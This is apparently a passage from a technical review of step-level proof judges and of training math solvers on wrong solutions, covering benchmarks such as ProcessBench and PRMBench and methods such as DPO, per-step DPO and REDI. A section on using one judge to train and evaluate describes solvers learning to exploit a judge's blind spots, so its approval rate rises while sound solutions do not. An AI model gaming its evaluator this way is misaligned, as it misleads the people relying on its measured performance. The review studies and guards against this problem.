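Lean is a program that checks proofs written in a formal language and accepts a proof only if every step follows by its rules. If both the theorem and the proof are in Lean, nobody needs a judge to decide whether the proof is valid, but someone still has to confirm that the formal theorem is the intended one. Lean would reject the odd-number proof if the formal theorem were about any two odd numbers, but would accept it if the theorem also used the same *k* twice.

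Most proofs are written in ordinary language and are hard to translate into Lean. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues therefore use Lean to label training data for a judge that reads ordinary language. A model, usually Claude Sonnet 5, writes each step of a proof in both prose and Lean, without seeing whether Lean accepts the steps. It therefore can't use Lean's feedback to correct its mistakes, and the data contains errors it really makes. Steps before the first one Lean rejects are labeled correct, and that step and all later ones are labeled incorrect. Another model removes proofs in which only the Lean code was wrong.

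This produced 10,634 proofs with about 152,000 labelled steps, without human labelling. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen judge trained on them marked every step correctly in 74.7% of test proofs, compared with 60.3% for the same model trained on PRM800K's human labels. It also scored 9.7 and 9.4 points higher on two human-graded sets of olympiad-level proofs and solutions. On ProcessBench, where most problems have a final answer, the judge trained on human labels scored 83.0 and the judge trained on the proofs scored 74.9.

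The labels are exact for the Lean code but not for the prose. When Claude Opus 5 reviewed 30 supposedly wrong steps from each of the two most common types of mathematical error, it found 13 of each 30 to be sound. In most of these cases, the Lean version of the step had failed for a technical reason, and the filtering model had misclassified this as a mathematical error.

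## Testing a judge: what the benchmarks measure and miss

Researchers test a judge by giving it solutions whose faults they already know and counting how often its verdicts match the labels. The result depends on the question they ask. A judge might correctly prefer solution A of the pens problem to solution B when it sees both, yet accept B on its own, or reject B but blame the wrong step.

### ProcessBench: finding the first wrong step

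Many of the scores in earlier sections come from *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a set of 3,400 worked solutions to mathematics problems. The judge must name the earliest wrong step or say there is no error. For the pens problem, the right response is "no error" for A and step 2 for both B and C. A judge that rejects C but blames its first step gets no credit. The task stops at the first error because later steps are hard to label. If a solution finds *x* = 2 when *x* is really 3, the algebra that follows can be valid even though it relies on a wrong value.

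The problems range from grade-school exercises (GSM8K) to olympiad questions (OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH). Twelve open models wrote the solutions, so the errors are ones that solvers actually make. The set began with equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers, and annotators with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics then looked for the first error in each. Of the 1,700 solutions with a right answer, 521 contained an error, and the share rose from 3.5% on GSM8K to 51.8% on Omni-MATH. These 521 solutions resemble B, and a judge that checks only the final answer will get them wrong.

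The score, which the paper calls F1, is the harmonic mean of two accuracies:

$$F_1=\frac{2\,a_{\text{flawed}}\,a_{\text{sound}}}{a_{\text{flawed}}+a_{\text{sound}}}.$$

Here $a_{\text{flawed}}$ is the share of flawed solutions in which the judge finds the right step, and $a_{\text{sound}}$ is the share of sound solutions that it accepts. A judge with 60% on flawed solutions and 90% on sound ones scores

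$$\frac{2\times 0.6\times 0.9}{0.6+0.9}=0.72,\text{ or }72\%.$$

A judge that approves everything finds the error in 0% of flawed solutions and accepts 100% of sound ones, so its F1 is zero. Its plain accuracy would be 35%, because about a third of the solutions are sound. Some real judges come close to approving everything. On OlympiadBench, Qwen2.5-Math-72B accepted 97.3% of sound solutions but found the error in only 19.5% of flawed ones. Its F1 was 32.5, while the ordinary average of the two figures is 58.4.

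The formula weights the two accuracies equally, so a judge with 90% accuracy on flawed solutions and 60% on sound ones also scores 72%, although it would filter training data very differently.

### PRMBench: nine kinds of inserted error

ProcessBench does not sort errors by type. To find out which types judges miss, Song, Su and colleagues (2025), in *PRMBench*, took correct solutions from PRM800K and had GPT-4o rewrite them to include a particular kind of fault. Their benchmark has 6,216 solutions in nine categories. Applied to solution A, four of the categories might look like this:

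- *Redundancy:* the solution adds that twelve pens also make two groups of six. This is true but unnecessary, and PRMBench counts it as an error.
- *Contradiction:* the solution finds four groups, then multiplies as if there were five.
- *Missing condition:* the solution multiplies 4 by 2 without establishing what a group costs.
- *Another valid method:* one pen costs two-thirds of a pound, and 12 × 2/3 = 8. Here nothing is wrong, and the judge should accept every step.

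The other categories cover circular arguments, false statements, false statements made with great confidence, rules that don't apply to the problem, and subtle traps.

The overall score combines how well a judge identifies wrong steps with how well it identifies right ones. Random guessing scores 50, and people scored 83.8. In the original tests, the best models, Gemini 2.0 Thinking and o1-mini, both scored 68.8, though o1-mini's score comes from a sample of only 394 items. The Math-Shepherd judge scored 47.0, worse than guessing.

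Many judges were too lenient. ReasonEval-7B, which judges individual steps, was right about 95.5% of the correct steps but only 21.2% of the wrong ones. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) describes a way to partly correct this by altering a judge's internal activations to change its strictness. The method raised an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's ProcessBench score to 72.3, above the 71.6 of the unadjusted 14-billion-parameter version. One judge may therefore outscore another because of how readily it flags errors rather than how well it understands the mathematics.

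Song and colleagues also had seven step judges choose among eight solutions and compared the results with the judges' PRMBench scores. The two rankings were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of −0.05. The Math-Shepherd judge scored lowest of the seven on PRMBench but chose a right answer slightly more often than a Qwen judge that scored 65.5. Gan and colleagues' judge did worse than a Qwen judge on ProcessBench but slightly better at choosing solutions. As in the earlier best-of-8 tests, a judge gets full credit for choosing solution B.

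### Right answers with a corrupted step

*Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2026) directly tests cases like B. Its benchmark, M-JudgeBench, uses problems that combine text with images. For 738 of the benchmark's 3,712 pairs, a model inserted one fault into a solution to an easy problem without changing the right final answer. The fault was a misread image, a logical error or a small slip, such as a copying mistake. The judge sees the clean and corrupted solutions together and has to choose the clean one.

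Large models did well on these pairs, where guessing would score 50%. GPT-5 in its reasoning mode chose correctly in about 97% of pairs with a misread image or logical error, and in 82% of pairs with a small slip. R1-Reward, a smaller model trained as a judge, scored 79% to 80% on misread images and logical errors, and 63% on small slips.

These scores probably overstate how often the same models would catch B's subtraction. The judge sees the clean version beside the corrupted one, so any difference between them points to the fault. In most uses, a judge has no clean copy to compare against.

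### The best scores in late 2026

In October 2026, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues tested four leading commercial models and several small Qwen3 models with the same instructions. The table also includes *Hard2Verify* (2025), which uses solutions that the strongest models of its time wrote for recent olympiad problems. Its score is the average of two accuracies, one on sound solutions and one on flawed solutions. The PRMBench column gives the share of solutions on which the judge located the first error, so it can't be compared with the overall PRMBench scores above.

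| Judge | ProcessBench F1 | PRMBench, first error (%) | Hard2Verify (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.9 | 48.6 | 83.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 84.7 | 48.6 | 86.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 84.5 | 47.6 | 81.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 79.8 | 47.1 | 85.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on PRM800K | 83.0 | 43.3 | 63.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 79.5 | 47.6 | 52.4 |

Claude Sonnet 5 has the highest ProcessBench score in the table, but its lead over the other two Claude models is no larger than the variation between runs. Zheng and colleagues reported a higher score, 87.9, for an older model, o1-mini, in 2024. This does not show that newer models are worse judges, because Zheng and colleagues asked only for the first wrong step, while Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues asked for a label on every step.

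ProcessBench now barely separates strong judges from weak ones. The small judge trained on PRM800K scores within two points of Sonnet 5 on ProcessBench, but 20 points below it on Hard2Verify. The small judge's training data resembles the short solutions in ProcessBench.

PRMBench's first-error measure separates them even less, since an untrained 8-billion-parameter model does as well as the commercial ones. The labels may partly explain this, because about a quarter of the solutions contain redundant or circular steps, and a judge asked whether each step is correct can reasonably accept a true but redundant one.

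In November, *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) reported an overall PRMBench score of 74.6 for a 14-billion-parameter judge that reads the steps both before and after the one it is judging. That was the highest score in the paper's comparison, but all the general-purpose models included date from 2024. The same judge scored 75.8 on ProcessBench, well below the leaders.

### Order, length, authorship and difficulty

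Some irrelevant features affect a judge's verdict. The order of two solutions is the easiest to test, because researchers can swap them and ask again. A judge that always picks the first solution averages 50% across the two orders, but scores zero if it has to be right in both. Whitehouse and colleagues reduced this bias in J1 by rewarding the judge only when it was right in both orders, and removed it by scoring each solution separately.

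To test for length bias, Chen and colleagues paired short and long solutions to the same problem and varied which one was correct. GPT-5 without extended reasoning chose correctly 77% of the time when the right solution was long, but 42% when it was short. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had the opposite bias, choosing correctly 40% of the time when the right solution was long and 77% when it was short. Because the direction of the bias differs between judges, a correction that penalises length would make the Qwen model worse.

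To address this, the group added 13,000 training pairs in which length did not predict correctness. Their 8-billion-parameter judge scored 26.2% on the whole length test when trained only on existing preference data, and 34.2% with the new pairs added. Using the new pairs in reinforcement learning instead raised the score to 44.5%. That is still below the 50% expected from guessing, mainly because most of the test pairs are very hard, as described below. The new pairs had the same structure as the test. On two outside benchmarks, the reinforcement-learning version beat the judge trained only on existing data by 3.6 points and 0.1 points.

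The effect of authorship is harder to isolate, because a judge may favour its own model family's solutions and that family may also write better ones. A fair test has to hold quality constant, for example by pairing two sound versions of the same solution from different families and counting how often the judge picks its own family's version.

A related problem is that a model that makes an error while writing a proof may make the same error while checking it. The October 2026 results contain a hint of this. Claude models, mostly Sonnet 5, wrote the proofs in Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues' own benchmark, and Sonnet 5 was the worst of the four commercial judges at labelling their steps. It labelled every step correctly in 71.7% of proofs, compared with 80.3% for Opus 5, although it beat Opus 5 on Hard2Verify. But the comparison wasn't designed to test for this problem, and the other two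 Claude models did better than GPT-5.6 Sol, so there is no sign of a weakness across the family. Using a judge from an unrelated family at least avoids having a model check proofs written by its own family.

Judges also struggle with problems they can't solve. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o's F1 fell from 79.2 on GSM8K to 53.5 on Omni-MATH. M-JudgeBench includes problems that every sampled solver got wrong, and asks the judge to choose between the right answer with no working and a worked solution that ends in a wrong answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the right answer 23% of the time, and an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model did so only 3% of the time. Preferring the worked solution is partly reasonable, since a judge that can't solve the problem has only the working to go on. But it also means that fluent wrong reasoning misleads judges most on the problems where solvers most need correction.

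Making the judge a better solver is not enough to fix this. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained copies of Qwen3-4B on different tasks for the same number of updates. Training one copy on final-answer problems raised its accuracy on similar problems from 30.0% to 47.5%, but its ProcessBench score fell from 74.3 to 71.2. Another copy, trained to judge PRM800K solutions, scored 83.0 on ProcessBench.

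### Artificial errors and natural ones

Inserting errors produces test data with little effort, and the tester knows where each error is. But inserted errors may be easier to find than natural ones. In M-JudgeBench, Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the better solution in 92% to 99% of pairs with an inserted error. When one model had written both solutions and one contained a natural error, Gemini was right 74% of the time for short solutions and 70% for long ones. GPT-5 in reasoning mode was right 82% to 97% of the time with inserted errors. With natural errors, it was right 57% of the time for short solutions and 58% for long ones.

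The problems differed too, which weakens the comparison. The inserted faults were in easy problems that several models had answered correctly, while the natural errors came from problems that at least one solver had sometimes failed. The gap therefore reflects both the use of artificial errors and the difficulty of the problems. Even so, a high score on inserted faults is poor evidence that a judge can find natural ones.

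Generated test data can also give away the answer. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues searched their flawed proofs for wrong steps that contained words marking them as wrong, such as "invalid" or "does not follow". Such wording appeared in 55.2% of flawed proofs from an earlier version of their method, but in only 2.3% from the final version. A judge could have scored well on the earlier proofs by spotting those words.

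GPT-4o's rewriting also introduced some mistakes into PRMBench. Volunteers checked a tenth of the items and judged just over 92% of the changes correct and reasonable, so up to 8% of the labels may be unreliable.

### From mathematics to other subjects

ProcessBench and the main version of PRMBench contain only mathematics, and judges often do much worse on other kinds of problems. For example, the judge that Pisano and Navigli trained on PRM800K scored less than half as well outside mathematics. They also cite Molfese and colleagues (2026), who found that leading step judges struggled there too, particularly with common-sense reasoning.

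Some skill does transfer to new kinds of tasks. Zhang and colleagues tested their judge on records of AI agents doing household tasks in a text-based world, shopping online and answering research questions. Without further training for these tasks, the 14-billion-parameter version found the first error in 54.0% of cases, compared with 45.0% for the best method based on GPT-4.1 and 28.0% for simply prompting GPT-4.1. On ProcessBench, the same judge found the first error in 62% to 73% of flawed solutions, depending on the problem set.

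*AgentProcessBench* (2026) provides human step labels for agents that use tools, but its first-error score is less strict than ProcessBench's. The score is the share of all records on which the judge and the annotators agree on where the first error is, or agree that there is none. If 40% of the records had no error, a judge that approved everything would score 40%. Scores with similar names from different fields can therefore reward different behaviour.

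### When the labels are in dispute

Human labels limit what any benchmark can measure. In ProcessBench, three experts marked each solution, and a fourth or fifth joined if they disagreed. Even among the flawed Omni-MATH solutions kept in the benchmark, the first three experts agreed on only 47.8%. The experts also had reference solutions, because they had hesitated when they did not know how to solve a problem themselves.

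Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30% of all solutions, mainly because no three of the five experts agreed. This makes the remaining labels more reliable but also removes many of the hardest cases, so a judge's score on the rest probably overstates how well it would do on everything a solver writes.

Some labels are surely still wrong. If 10% of the flawed solutions had the wrong step marked, a perfect judge would get 90% on flawed solutions and 100% on sound ones, for an F1 of 94.7. When several models score about 85, label errors may explain part of the gap to 100, and a half-point difference between models means little.

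Some disagreements about whether a step is wrong come from different definitions of an error. ProcessBench counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects the validity of the solution, while the Lean-based labels can mark a true step wrong because its justification is inadequate. One proof in Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues' benchmark defines a symbol at step 19 and then stops without reaching its conclusion. Their rule counts the last step as wrong, but all four commercial models accepted every step. Each step may well be correct even though the proof is incomplete, so whether the models failed depends on what the tester counts as a wrong step.

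### Using one judge to train and to evaluate

When researchers train a solver on a judge's verdicts, they can't use the same judge to find out whether the solver improved. Training rewards whatever the judge accepts, including its mistakes. Suppose a judge accepts every solution like A or B and rejects every solution like C, and that training changes 100 of the solver's solutions as follows:

| | Sound, like A | Right answer, bad step, like B | Wrong answer, like C | Accepted by the judge |
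|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60 | 10 | 30 | 70 |
| After training | 60 | 35 | 5 | 95 |

The solver's score from the judge rose by 25 points, but the number of sound solutions did not change. The judge also became less reliable, although it was the same model throughout. It accepted 10 of the 40 flawed solutions before the solver's training and 35 of 40 afterwards, because the solver now makes mostly the kind of error that the judge misses. A benchmark score from before training does not measure this shift.

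Yang and colleagues warn that solvers and judges can adapt to each other in this way while performance by independent criteria stalls or falls. A good benchmark score does not protect against this, since Gadetsky and colleagues found that solvers learned to exploit a judge faster when it was trained on human step labels than when it was trained without labels.

A separate judge helps if it makes different mistakes. One that rejects four out of five solutions like B would accept 62 solutions before training and 67 afterwards, so the measured gain would be 5 points instead of 25. But the 26 proofs that all four commercial models mislabelled suggest that judges from different companies often miss the same errors, and two models from one family may have even more of these errors in common.

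People can check for errors that all the judges miss. If experts labelled a random sample of 200 solutions from the trained solver in this example, their estimate of the share that is sound would usually fall within about 7 percentage points of the true 60%. That is precise enough to show that the judge's figure of 95% is too high. The sample has to come from the trained solver because its earlier solutions would contain too few of the errors that training encouraged.

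The same caution applies when a judge's training data and benchmark come from one source. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter judge scored 74.7% on their own benchmark, ahead of Claude Sonnet 5 at 71.7%. On Hard2Verify, which other researchers built, the judge scored 72.8%, behind Sonnet 5 at 83.1%.

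## Adding wrong solutions to the solver's fine-tuning

STaR and rejection sampling train a solver only on right solutions, and V-STaR uses the wrong ones only to train the judge. In 2024, researchers began to train the solver on both kinds. Early results depended heavily on the loss function. One variant of DPO raised accuracy far more than imitation, while plain DPO did worse than imitation on the same problems.

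### Pairing right and wrong attempts

Pang and colleagues started from Llama-2-70B-chat and about 7,500 GSM8K training problems. In each round, the current solver generated 30 solutions to every problem. The researchers sorted these by whether the final answer was correct and formed ten pairs per problem, each with one right and one wrong solution. They included the human-written solution among the right ones, so problems the solver always failed still yielded pairs, and they dropped problems with no wrong solutions. This gave 55,000 to 60,000 pairs per round. In the last two rounds they made the sampling more random, hoping the improved solver would still make enough mistakes.

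Their loss for a pair is the DPO loss plus a term that imitates the right solution:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\rho(y_w)-\beta\log\rho(y_l)\big)-\alpha\,\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{|y_w|}.$$

Here $y_w$ is the right solution, $y_l$ is the wrong one, $|y_w|$ is the number of tokens in the right one, and $\rho$ is the probability ratio from the DPO formula. The constant $\alpha$ weights the imitation term. The group used $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, with the previous round's solver as the reference model. The Think-J judge, described earlier, used nearly the same loss to learn from good and bad analyses.

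The table shows GSM8K accuracy after one round of each kind of training.

| Training | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 55.6 |
| Imitating human-written solutions | 63.5 |
| Imitating right samples | 65.2 |
| Imitating right samples, with twice the data | 66.9 |
| Plain DPO | 61.8 |
| Imitating right samples, then plain DPO | 60.3 |
| DPO plus imitation | 73.1 |
| DPO plus imitation, with twice the data | 74.8 |

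The combined loss beat imitation by 7.9 points. Both runs used the same right solutions, but the combined run also trained on a wrong solution alongside each right one, which roughly doubled the amount of text. Doubling the data for imitation added only 1.7 points, so the amount of text explains little of the gap.

Three more rounds raised accuracy to 78.0%, 81.1% and 81.6%. The second round did better than one round on twice the data, which suggests that fresh samples from an improved solver help more than extra samples from the old one. But the group ran imitation for only one round, so there is no imitation result to compare fairly with the 81.6%, and the first-round results are better evidence for using wrong solutions.

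The benefit varied between tasks. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the untrained model scored 12.5%, imitation 16.8%, plain DPO 12.4% and the combined loss 17.7%, so adding wrong solutions to imitation gained less than a percentage point. On ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, the untrained model scored 77.8%, imitation 79.8%, plain DPO 82.8% and the combined loss 84.8%, so even plain DPO beat imitation.

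To find out why imitation fell short on GSM8K, Pang and colleagues tracked the log-probabilities of the paired solutions during training. When the solver imitated right solutions, the wrong ones became more likely too, and the log-probabilities of the two stayed close. This makes sense because right and wrong attempts at a problem have a lot in common. For example, imitating solution A of the pens problem teaches the solver to form four groups of three, which is also how solution C starts. With the combined loss, the right solutions became more likely and the wrong ones less likely. The group measured these changes, but hypothesized that they caused the difference in accuracy.

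### How DPO can make the right solution less likely

With plain DPO, the probability of the right solutions on GSM8K fell during training, even though their margin over the wrong ones kept growing. This is called *likelihood displacement*.

Suppose a right and a wrong solution both start with a log-probability of −50. After training, the right one is at −60 and the wrong one at −90. Their log-ratios to the reference model are −10 and −40. With $\beta=0.1$, the loss is

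$$-\log\sigma\big(0.1\times(-10)-0.1\times(-40)\big)=-\log\sigma(3)\approx 0.05.$$

The loss has fallen from 0.69, so the training looks successful, but the right solution is now $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times less likely than before. The wrong solution's probability has fallen by an even larger factor. The probability taken from both solutions has gone to other texts, which may be no better.

The loss allows this because it depends only on the gap between the two solutions' log-probabilities. Solutions A and C open with the same words about four groups of three. Those words have the same probability in both solutions, so they cancel in the subtraction, and the DPO loss doesn't change if they become much less likely.

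The imitation term counts every token of the right solution. Suppose both solutions have 100 tokens. With the right solution at −60, the imitation term is 0.60 and the total loss is about 0.65. If training had instead moved the right solution up to −45 and the wrong one down to −75, the gap would still be 30, but the imitation term would be 0.45 and the total about 0.50. The combined loss is therefore lower for the second outcome, while the plain DPO loss is the same for both.

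The balance between the terms also changes during training. At the start, DPO's push to widen the gap is five times as strong as the imitation term's push to raise the right solution's probability (0.05 against 0.01 per unit of log-probability). Once the gap reaches 30, DPO's push has shrunk to about 0.005, while the imitation term's is still 0.01. This change makes displacement less likely but doesn't rule it out, since even the displaced outcome has a lower total loss than the starting point's 1.19. In Pang and colleagues' runs, the imitation term was enough to make the right solutions more likely.

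Displacement does not fully explain plain DPO's poor results. Under plain DPO, the right solutions became very slightly more likely on both MATH and ARC-Challenge, but accuracy rose by five points on ARC-Challenge and did not improve on MATH.

### When displacement occurs

*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) derives a rule for a single DPO update. A response becomes more likely if it wins a larger share of its comparisons in the data than the model currently predicts, and less likely if it wins a smaller share. Before training, the model is identical to the reference model, so it predicts a win rate of one half for every response. A response that wins only one comparison in three should therefore become less likely.

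By this rule, a right solution should always gain probability, because it wins every comparison with a wrong one. But the rule is based only on the pairs that contain the response. When Kim and colleagues trained on a single pair for one step, the preferred response became more likely and the rejected one less likely, as predicted. A third response, similar in meaning to the preferred one, also became more likely. When they took one step on many pairs at once, many of the preferred responses became less likely. They attribute this partly to similarity between responses, because an update that changes the probability of one response also changes the probabilities of similar ones. Right and wrong solutions to the same problem are often very similar, so preferred responses are especially prone to this effect in reasoning data.

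Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, found a further cause in DPO's derivation. The derivation starts from a penalty for straying from the reference model, which should apply to every possible response. They proved that the same loss results if the penalty applies only to responses in the training data. Then a response whose probability is $t$ times its reference value contributes a penalty proportional to $t\log t$. This is smallest at $t=1/e$, or about 0.37, so minimising the penalty makes the response less likely than it was under the reference model. If some response outside the data is at least as good as those in it, the optimal model gives every response in the data, preferred or rejected, at most 37% of its reference probability.

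The group replaced $t\log t$ with $(\log t)^2/2$, which is smallest at $t=1$, where the probability hasn't changed. In their tests on summaries of Reddit posts, the new loss reduced displacement and performed about as well as DPO. They did not test it on mathematical reasoning.

### How right answers can entrench faulty steps

Imitation has another weakness besides making wrong solutions more likely. In *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning* (2024), Setlur, Garg and colleagues examined what happens when even the right solutions contain bad steps.

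In one study, researchers had GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro write new problems in the style of GSM8K and MATH, with solutions, and fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models on sets of 8,000 to 128,000 problems. They then had each fine-tuned model write its own solutions to the same problems, kept up to four different correct ones per problem, and trained the original model on those. This worked as well as training on twice as many problems with the larger models' solutions, partly because a model learns text similar to its own more easily and memorises less of it. Even with one solution per problem, training on the solver's own solutions gave accuracy more than a percentage point higher than training on the larger models' solutions.

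However, adding more right solutions to a fixed set of problems eventually stopped helping, and on GSM8K it made the solver worse. Setlur and colleagues suspected that the cause was bad steps in solutions that pass a final-answer check. A solver that imitates such a solution learns to write the bad step and continue as if it were correct. The solution still reaches the right answer on the training problem, but the same step may produce a wrong answer on a new one. For example, a solver that learned solution B's subtraction would say that twelve pens cost £8 if three cost £5, although the right answer is £20.

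To test this, the group inserted bad steps into correct solutions. They chose steps that usually led the solver to a wrong answer, but every altered solution still ended with the correct one. A solver trained on these solutions did worse than the one that had only imitated the larger models. The group then trained it further with *per-step DPO*, a method that uses wrong solutions, and its accuracy rose by more than six points.

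### Finding the step where a solution goes wrong

Per-step DPO, which Setlur and colleagues adapted from an earlier method called Self-Explore, penalises a wrong solution only up to the step from which the solver no longer recovers. They call this step the *first pit*. To find it, they sampled eight wrong solutions to each problem and had the solver continue several times from the end of every step. For each step $i$ they estimated

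$$Q_i=1-(1-q_i)^5,\qquad A_i=Q_i-Q_{i-1},$$

where $q_i$ is the chance that one continuation after step $i$ reaches the right answer. $Q_i$ is then the chance that at least one of five does, and the advantage $A_i$ is the change that step $i$ makes. Because the solver gets five chances to recover, a step scores badly only if the solver can rarely get past it.

The group illustrates the idea with the problem of finding the price of an apple when four apples and three pears cost $25 and seven apples and six pears cost $49. A wrong solution first adds the two equations to get 11 apples and 9 pears for $74, which is true but not helpful. It later includes a false guess that a pear costs $5. Suppose the solver succeeds 60% of the time from the start, 40% after the addition and 2% after the guess. The values of $Q$ are then 0.99, 0.92 and 0.10, so the addition has an advantage of only −0.07 and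 the guess has one of −0.82. Per-step DPO uses the wrong solution up to and including the guess as the rejected text, and a complete right solution as the preferred text.

Plain DPO would penalise the whole wrong solution, including any later algebra that follows correctly from the false price. Cutting the text removes those later steps, so the guess makes up more of what the loss penalises. The rejected text still includes the sound steps before the guess. These cancel if the right solution opens with the same steps, but otherwise the loss still penalises them to some extent.

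Setlur and colleagues proved a stronger result for an idealised version in which both texts share all the steps before the one in question, and the method draws the preferred step according to its advantage. In that case, the best solver for the DPO loss is also the one that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\sum_i e^{A_i/\beta}\,\log\pi(y_i\mid x,y_{<i}),$$

where $y_i$ is now a whole step. This is imitation with a different weight on each step. With $\beta=0.5$, the addition in the example would get a weight of 0.87 and the false guess 0.19, while ordinary imitation would weight both at 1. The practical method pairs the cut-off text with a whole right solution, so the proof supports it only approximately.

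The method finds a bad step only if the solver tends to fail after it, so it would probably miss the fault in solution B, as would the step labels that come from continuations. The group also extended the search to right solutions, cutting them at the first step with a low $Q$. This improved results on MATH further, but the extended search has the same limitation.

Overtraining causes a related problem. Setlur and colleagues showed this with a toy task in which a model had to write out a path through a star-shaped graph. The hard part was choosing the first node after the centre, and imitation led the model to memorise that choice instead of working it out. Per-step DPO greatly reduced test errors when it started from a briefly trained model, but made no difference when it started from an overtrained one. The overtrained model had memorised the training paths so well that its continuations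 nearly always succeeded, which hid its failure to learn how to choose the first node.

### What the eightfold gain compares

Per-step DPO did as well as imitation on a set of problems eight times larger. The comparison counts the problems and solutions that GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini wrote. Imitation improves slowly with more data, so the gain in accuracy is smaller than the eightfold difference suggests. In the group's fitted curves, the error rate is proportional to the number of problems raised to the power −0.15 on GSM8K and −0.05 on MATH. Eight times as many problems would cut errors by about 27% on GSM8K and 10% on MATH, where an error rate of 60% would fall to about 54%.

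The comparison also leaves out the computation needed for sampling. If each of the eight wrong solutions has six steps and the solver writes only five continuations from each step, it writes 240 continuations per problem, which plain imitation does not need. Per-step DPO needs fewer problems and solutions from the larger models, but it may well use more computation overall. Imitating the solver's own right solutions is a closer comparison, because it also requires heavy sampling (100 attempts per problem), and it gave a twofold gain.

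Plain DPO on pairs of right and wrong solutions did not beat imitation, even after the group tuned $\beta$. Choosing the pairs that differed most in wording helped somewhat, but less than locating the bad step. In another experiment, the group trained the solver to imitate only high-advantage steps from both right and wrong solutions, without any penalty. This also prevented the decline that came from adding more right solutions. Some of the benefit therefore comes from knowing which steps are good, and the experiments don't show how much the penalty adds.

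### REDI: learning from a stronger model's mistakes

In the work described so far, the wrong solutions came from the solver itself. Many small models instead learn by *distillation*, training on the output of a stronger model, called the teacher. Researchers usually keep only the teacher's right solutions. In *Harnessing Negative Signals*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2026) used the wrong ones too.

Their data came from Open-R1, a public collection of reasoning traces by DeepSeek-R1. They counted a trace as right only if a rule-based checker and a language model judge both accepted it, so some of the "wrong" traces may be right ones that one of the two rejected. A model with 1.5 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, first imitated 78,000 right traces. It then trained on 53,000 pairs of right and wrong traces with a loss they call REDI:

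$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{REDI}}=\mathbb{E}\left[-\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{|y_w|}+\alpha\,\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{|y_l|}\right].$$

The first term trains the solver to imitate the right trace. The second penalises the wrong trace with a weight $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. The objective uses no reference model or logistic function.

Xu and colleagues arrived at this loss by studying $\beta$ in DPO. With $\beta=0.01$, the best accuracy on MATH-500, a 500-problem test, was about 81.2%. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.001 raised it to 82.3% but made training less stable. At high learning rates, accuracy and the probabilities of both right and wrong traces fell sharply. As $\beta$ approaches zero, DPO's extra weight on wrongly ranked pairs disappears, leaving REDI with $\alpha=1$. The group showed this formally for SimPO, a variant of DPO that has no reference model and averages log-probabilities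 over tokens.

REDI with $\alpha=1$ also collapsed at a high learning rate. Reducing the penalty to $\alpha=0.8$ prevented the collapse and allowed faster training. The table gives average accuracy on five benchmarks, with the standard error from sampling 16 answers per problem. All the methods in the table started from the same model, which had been trained for three passes over the right traces.

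| Second stage | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 41.9 ± 0.3 |
| DPO | 47.2 ± 0.4 |
| SimPO | 47.2 ± 0.4 |
| REDI, α = 1 | 47.7 ± 0.4 |
| REDI, α = 0.8 | 48.3 ± 0.3 |

REDI's lead over DPO is 1.1 points, about twice the standard error of the difference. That standard error does not include variation between training runs, and the group picked the best checkpoint from each run and tuned the settings on MATH-500, one of the five benchmarks. But the group also gave DPO plenty of tuning, trying eleven combinations of $\beta$ and learning rate. REDI's simpler loss seems at least as good as DPO here, and probably slightly better.

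The table also overstates what the wrong traces contributed. Two more passes of imitation, without any wrong traces, raised the starting model from 41.9% to 45.8%, and further passes brought little improvement. Starting from that stronger model, REDI reached 49.5%, which is 3.7 points above the best result from imitation alone. It is also slightly above the 48.6% scored by a model of the same size that DeepSeek had trained on 800,000 traces.

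Even this comparison gives REDI an extra stage of training. A run with $\alpha=0$ would control for this by training the model only to imitate the right traces in the same pairs for the same number of steps, but no such run is available. In the nearest available run, with $\alpha=0.2$, accuracy stayed close to the starting level. With $\alpha=0.5$, accuracy peaked at about 79.8% on MATH-500, still below the run with $\alpha=0.8$. This suggests that the penalty, not the additional imitation, produced most of the gain.

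Displacement also occurred in the successful run, with $\alpha=0.8$. The right traces became steadily less likely throughout training, yet accuracy rose. The loss can fall even as a right solution becomes less likely, if the wrong one's probability drops by enough. In the earlier example with 100-token solutions, the loss falls from 0.10 to −0.12 when the right solution's log-probability drops from −50 to −60 and the wrong one's drops from −50 to −90. A gradual fall in the probability of the right solutions in the data can therefore be harmless, provided the solver writes other right solutions. The pass@16 results for the REDI run in the table support this. They rose on four of the five benchmarks, though they fell from 86.7% to 81.9% on the fifth, AMC23. The warning sign is a sudden fall in the probability of the right traces together with a loss of accuracy.

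### Learning from a weaker model's attempts

REDI trains on a fixed collection of traces. In *on-policy distillation*, the student writes its own solutions during training, and the teacher scores every token. A token $y_t$ earns the reward

$$R_t=\log\frac{p_{\text{teacher}}}{p_{\text{student}}},$$

where $p_{\text{teacher}}$ and $p_{\text{student}}$ are the probabilities that the two models give to $y_t$ after the same preceding text. If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.05 and the student gives it 0.20, the reward is about −1.39 and training makes the token less likely. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.6, the reward is about +0.41 and the token becomes more likely.

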